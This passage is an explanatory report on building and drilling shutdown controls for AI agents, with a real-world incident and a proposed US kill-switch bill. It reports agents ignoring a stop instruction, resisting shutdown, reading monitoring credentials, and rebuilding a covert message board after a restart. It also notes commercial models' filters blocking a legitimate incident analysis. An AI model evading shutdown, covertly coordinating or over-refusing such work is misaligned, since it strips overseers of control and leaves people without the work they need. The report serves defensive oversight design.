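Naming one person as responsible for an agent shouldn't prevent others from stopping it. If the shop's technical manager is on a flight, a supervisor who sees the agent issuing an unusual number of refunds must be able to stop it without asking permission, and without having to justify herself if she was wrong. Only the technical manager or a named deputy should be able to authorize a restart, because the person under most pressure to restore service may not know what went wrong.

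Authority gets harder to settle when several organisations are involved. The shop runs the agent, but other companies run the model, the payment system and the mail server. Each has its own emergency contact and rules about who may call. The shop should list these contacts where staff can read them during an outage, and ask the payment provider in advance what proof it needs to freeze an account.

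### Keeping the control away from the agent

A stop control has to work on the software around the model, from an account that the agent can't use. Typing "stop" into the conversation only adds another written instruction, which the agent can ignore, as one did when a safety researcher told it to stop deleting her email.

During the events of 19 July, the agents read 956 secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. An agent might get access to a stop button in the same way, without looking for it, if the button's password is kept in the same store as other secrets. OpenAI now tells other organisations to expect models to attack the systems meant to control them.

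Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* reports that some AI models have already tried to resist being switched off. The same separation also protects against outside attackers and accidents, so an organisation doesn't have to work out how likely its own agent is to resist. An agent tidying up old files could delete the shutdown script as easily as a hostile agent could.

For the invented shop, the control could be a page on a separate account that disables the agent's model key, tool credentials and scheduler together. The agent has no login for the page, and edit_permissions stays forbidden, so it can't restore its own access. The shop also needs a second method that doesn't depend on its own network, such as a phone call to the payment provider, because the page may be useless if the company's login system fails during an incident.

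A safer design makes the agent stop by default. Its credentials could expire after ten minutes unless a separate monitor renews them. If an attacker disables the monitor, the agent loses access within ten minutes. However, an ordinary fault in the monitor also stops the agent.

### Drills and restarts

An organisation can't know its stop time without measuring it. A drill needs a harmless test agent that behaves like a real one. At the invented shop, the test agent could write the time to a file every few seconds, start a subagent that does the same, schedule a job for 15 minutes later, leave one request in the approval queue and send a one-cent refund to the shop's own card. A supervisor then presses the stop button while someone else watches what continues.

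Suppose the main agent stops after three minutes, but a scheduled job starts a new session at 15 minutes. The shop's stop time is then at least 15 minutes, whatever its control panel shows. Staff should check the stop time against the payment provider's and mail server's records, since the harness may record a stop that didn't reach every part of the system.

Some drills should take place at inconvenient times, such as a Saturday when the usual responder is unavailable, to test whether anyone else knows what to do. The agents moved through Hugging Face's systems over a weekend, and the company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

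Hugging Face had a second problem that a drill could expose. When it tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, their safety filters blocked requests containing real attack commands. It switched to an open model on its own machines and completed in hours an analysis that it says would usually take days. An organisation that relies on an AI model to investigate incidents should check that the model will do the work, and that cutting off the agent's access won't also cut off the investigators' access.

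Restarting agents deserves as much practice as stopping them. OpenAI resumed its evaluations two days after the July outage, once responders had removed shared credentials and blocked the flaw they had found. But the leaders of the response didn't yet understand the significance of the message board, and on 8 July agents built a new one by a different method. OpenAI notes that the agents' model had been trained while the earlier message board and internet access existed. Rebuilding the machines couldn't remove anything the model had learned during that time.

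Before restarting the agent, the shop should explain why it misbehaved and show with a test that the same cause no longer produces the same result. The shop can then restart it with fewer tools. For example, the agent might search help articles and draft replies for a day before it gets its refund credential back. If nobody can explain the incident, the shop may need to limit the agent to drafting replies.

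### Lost service and half-finished work

Stopping an agent causes problems, and staff will hesitate to press the button if those problems are ignored. The most obvious is lost service, because customers wait when the support agent stops. The shop can reduce this by routing tickets to people, but only if it still employs people who can answer them and have access to the tools. A hospital or power company that relied on an agent would need a much better fallback, because a sudden stop there could do more harm than the agent would.

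Stopping an agent partway through a task can cause new errors. For example, if the agent has sent a refund to the payment provider but hasn't yet marked the order as refunded, it will see an unpaid claim after the restart and pay again. Letting each call finish before stopping the agent avoids some of these errors but delays the shutdown. For refunds, it is safer to stop immediately and check the provider's records against the shop's orders before restarting, because the next call might issue another false refund.

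Both drawbacks are reasons to add smaller stops, not to go without a shutdown control. With smaller stops, staff who suspect a problem with one ticket don't have to choose between ignoring it and closing the whole service.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

A US bill, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917), would require the largest AI developers to maintain the technical ability to stop a model from running, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. It was introduced in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026.

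The bill covers AI systems whose computing power cost more than $100 million at market prices, but only if the company offers the system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The Department of Homeland Security would update these definitions every year. The invented shop would have no duties under the bill, but the company that supplies its model might.

The department could order a company to act after deciding that a "covered incident" had occurred. Such incidents include unintended conduct by an AI system that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million in damage. They also include interference with a lawful shutdown instruction, concealment from a monitoring system, and a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend. The last three require no deaths or financial damage. The threshold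 is therefore lower than *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH FOR AI* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026) suggests when it describes orders against systems that can cause "catastrophic harm".

A company could ask the department to reconsider a shutdown order within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. If the department didn't answer within five days, the request would fail, and the company could go to a federal appeals court. Disobeying an order could cost up to $20 million a day. Stopping first and disputing later makes sense in an emergency, but a mistaken order would also disrupt every business that uses the model, and the bill offers them no compensation.

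TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) raises the same concern about business continuity. The bill would partly address this by requiring the department, when it writes the rules, to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. The department would also have to consider milder steps, such as slowing a system down, disabling one capability or moving users to a backup or an earlier version. A business with a tested fallback would suffer less from an order, as it would from any other provider outage.

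The bill sets no maximum stop time and requires no drills. Companies would have to confirm to the department that they had carried out an order, and the department would have to verify this through an audit, an inspection or similar means. That verification would come only after an emergency, by which time a forgotten copy or a scheduled job has had time to run.

Lawmakers cited the Hugging Face attack in support of the bill, but the text on its sponsor's website is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack. The bill fits the case poorly because covered incidents exclude anything that happens within "structured testing", and the agents were taking a test. The government could argue that the exclusion ended when the agents left the controlled environment, but the company could dispute this while the agents kept running. The duty to maintain a shutdown capability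 would apply either way, though it might not have changed much in June, when the on-call staff considered stopping the run and advised against it.
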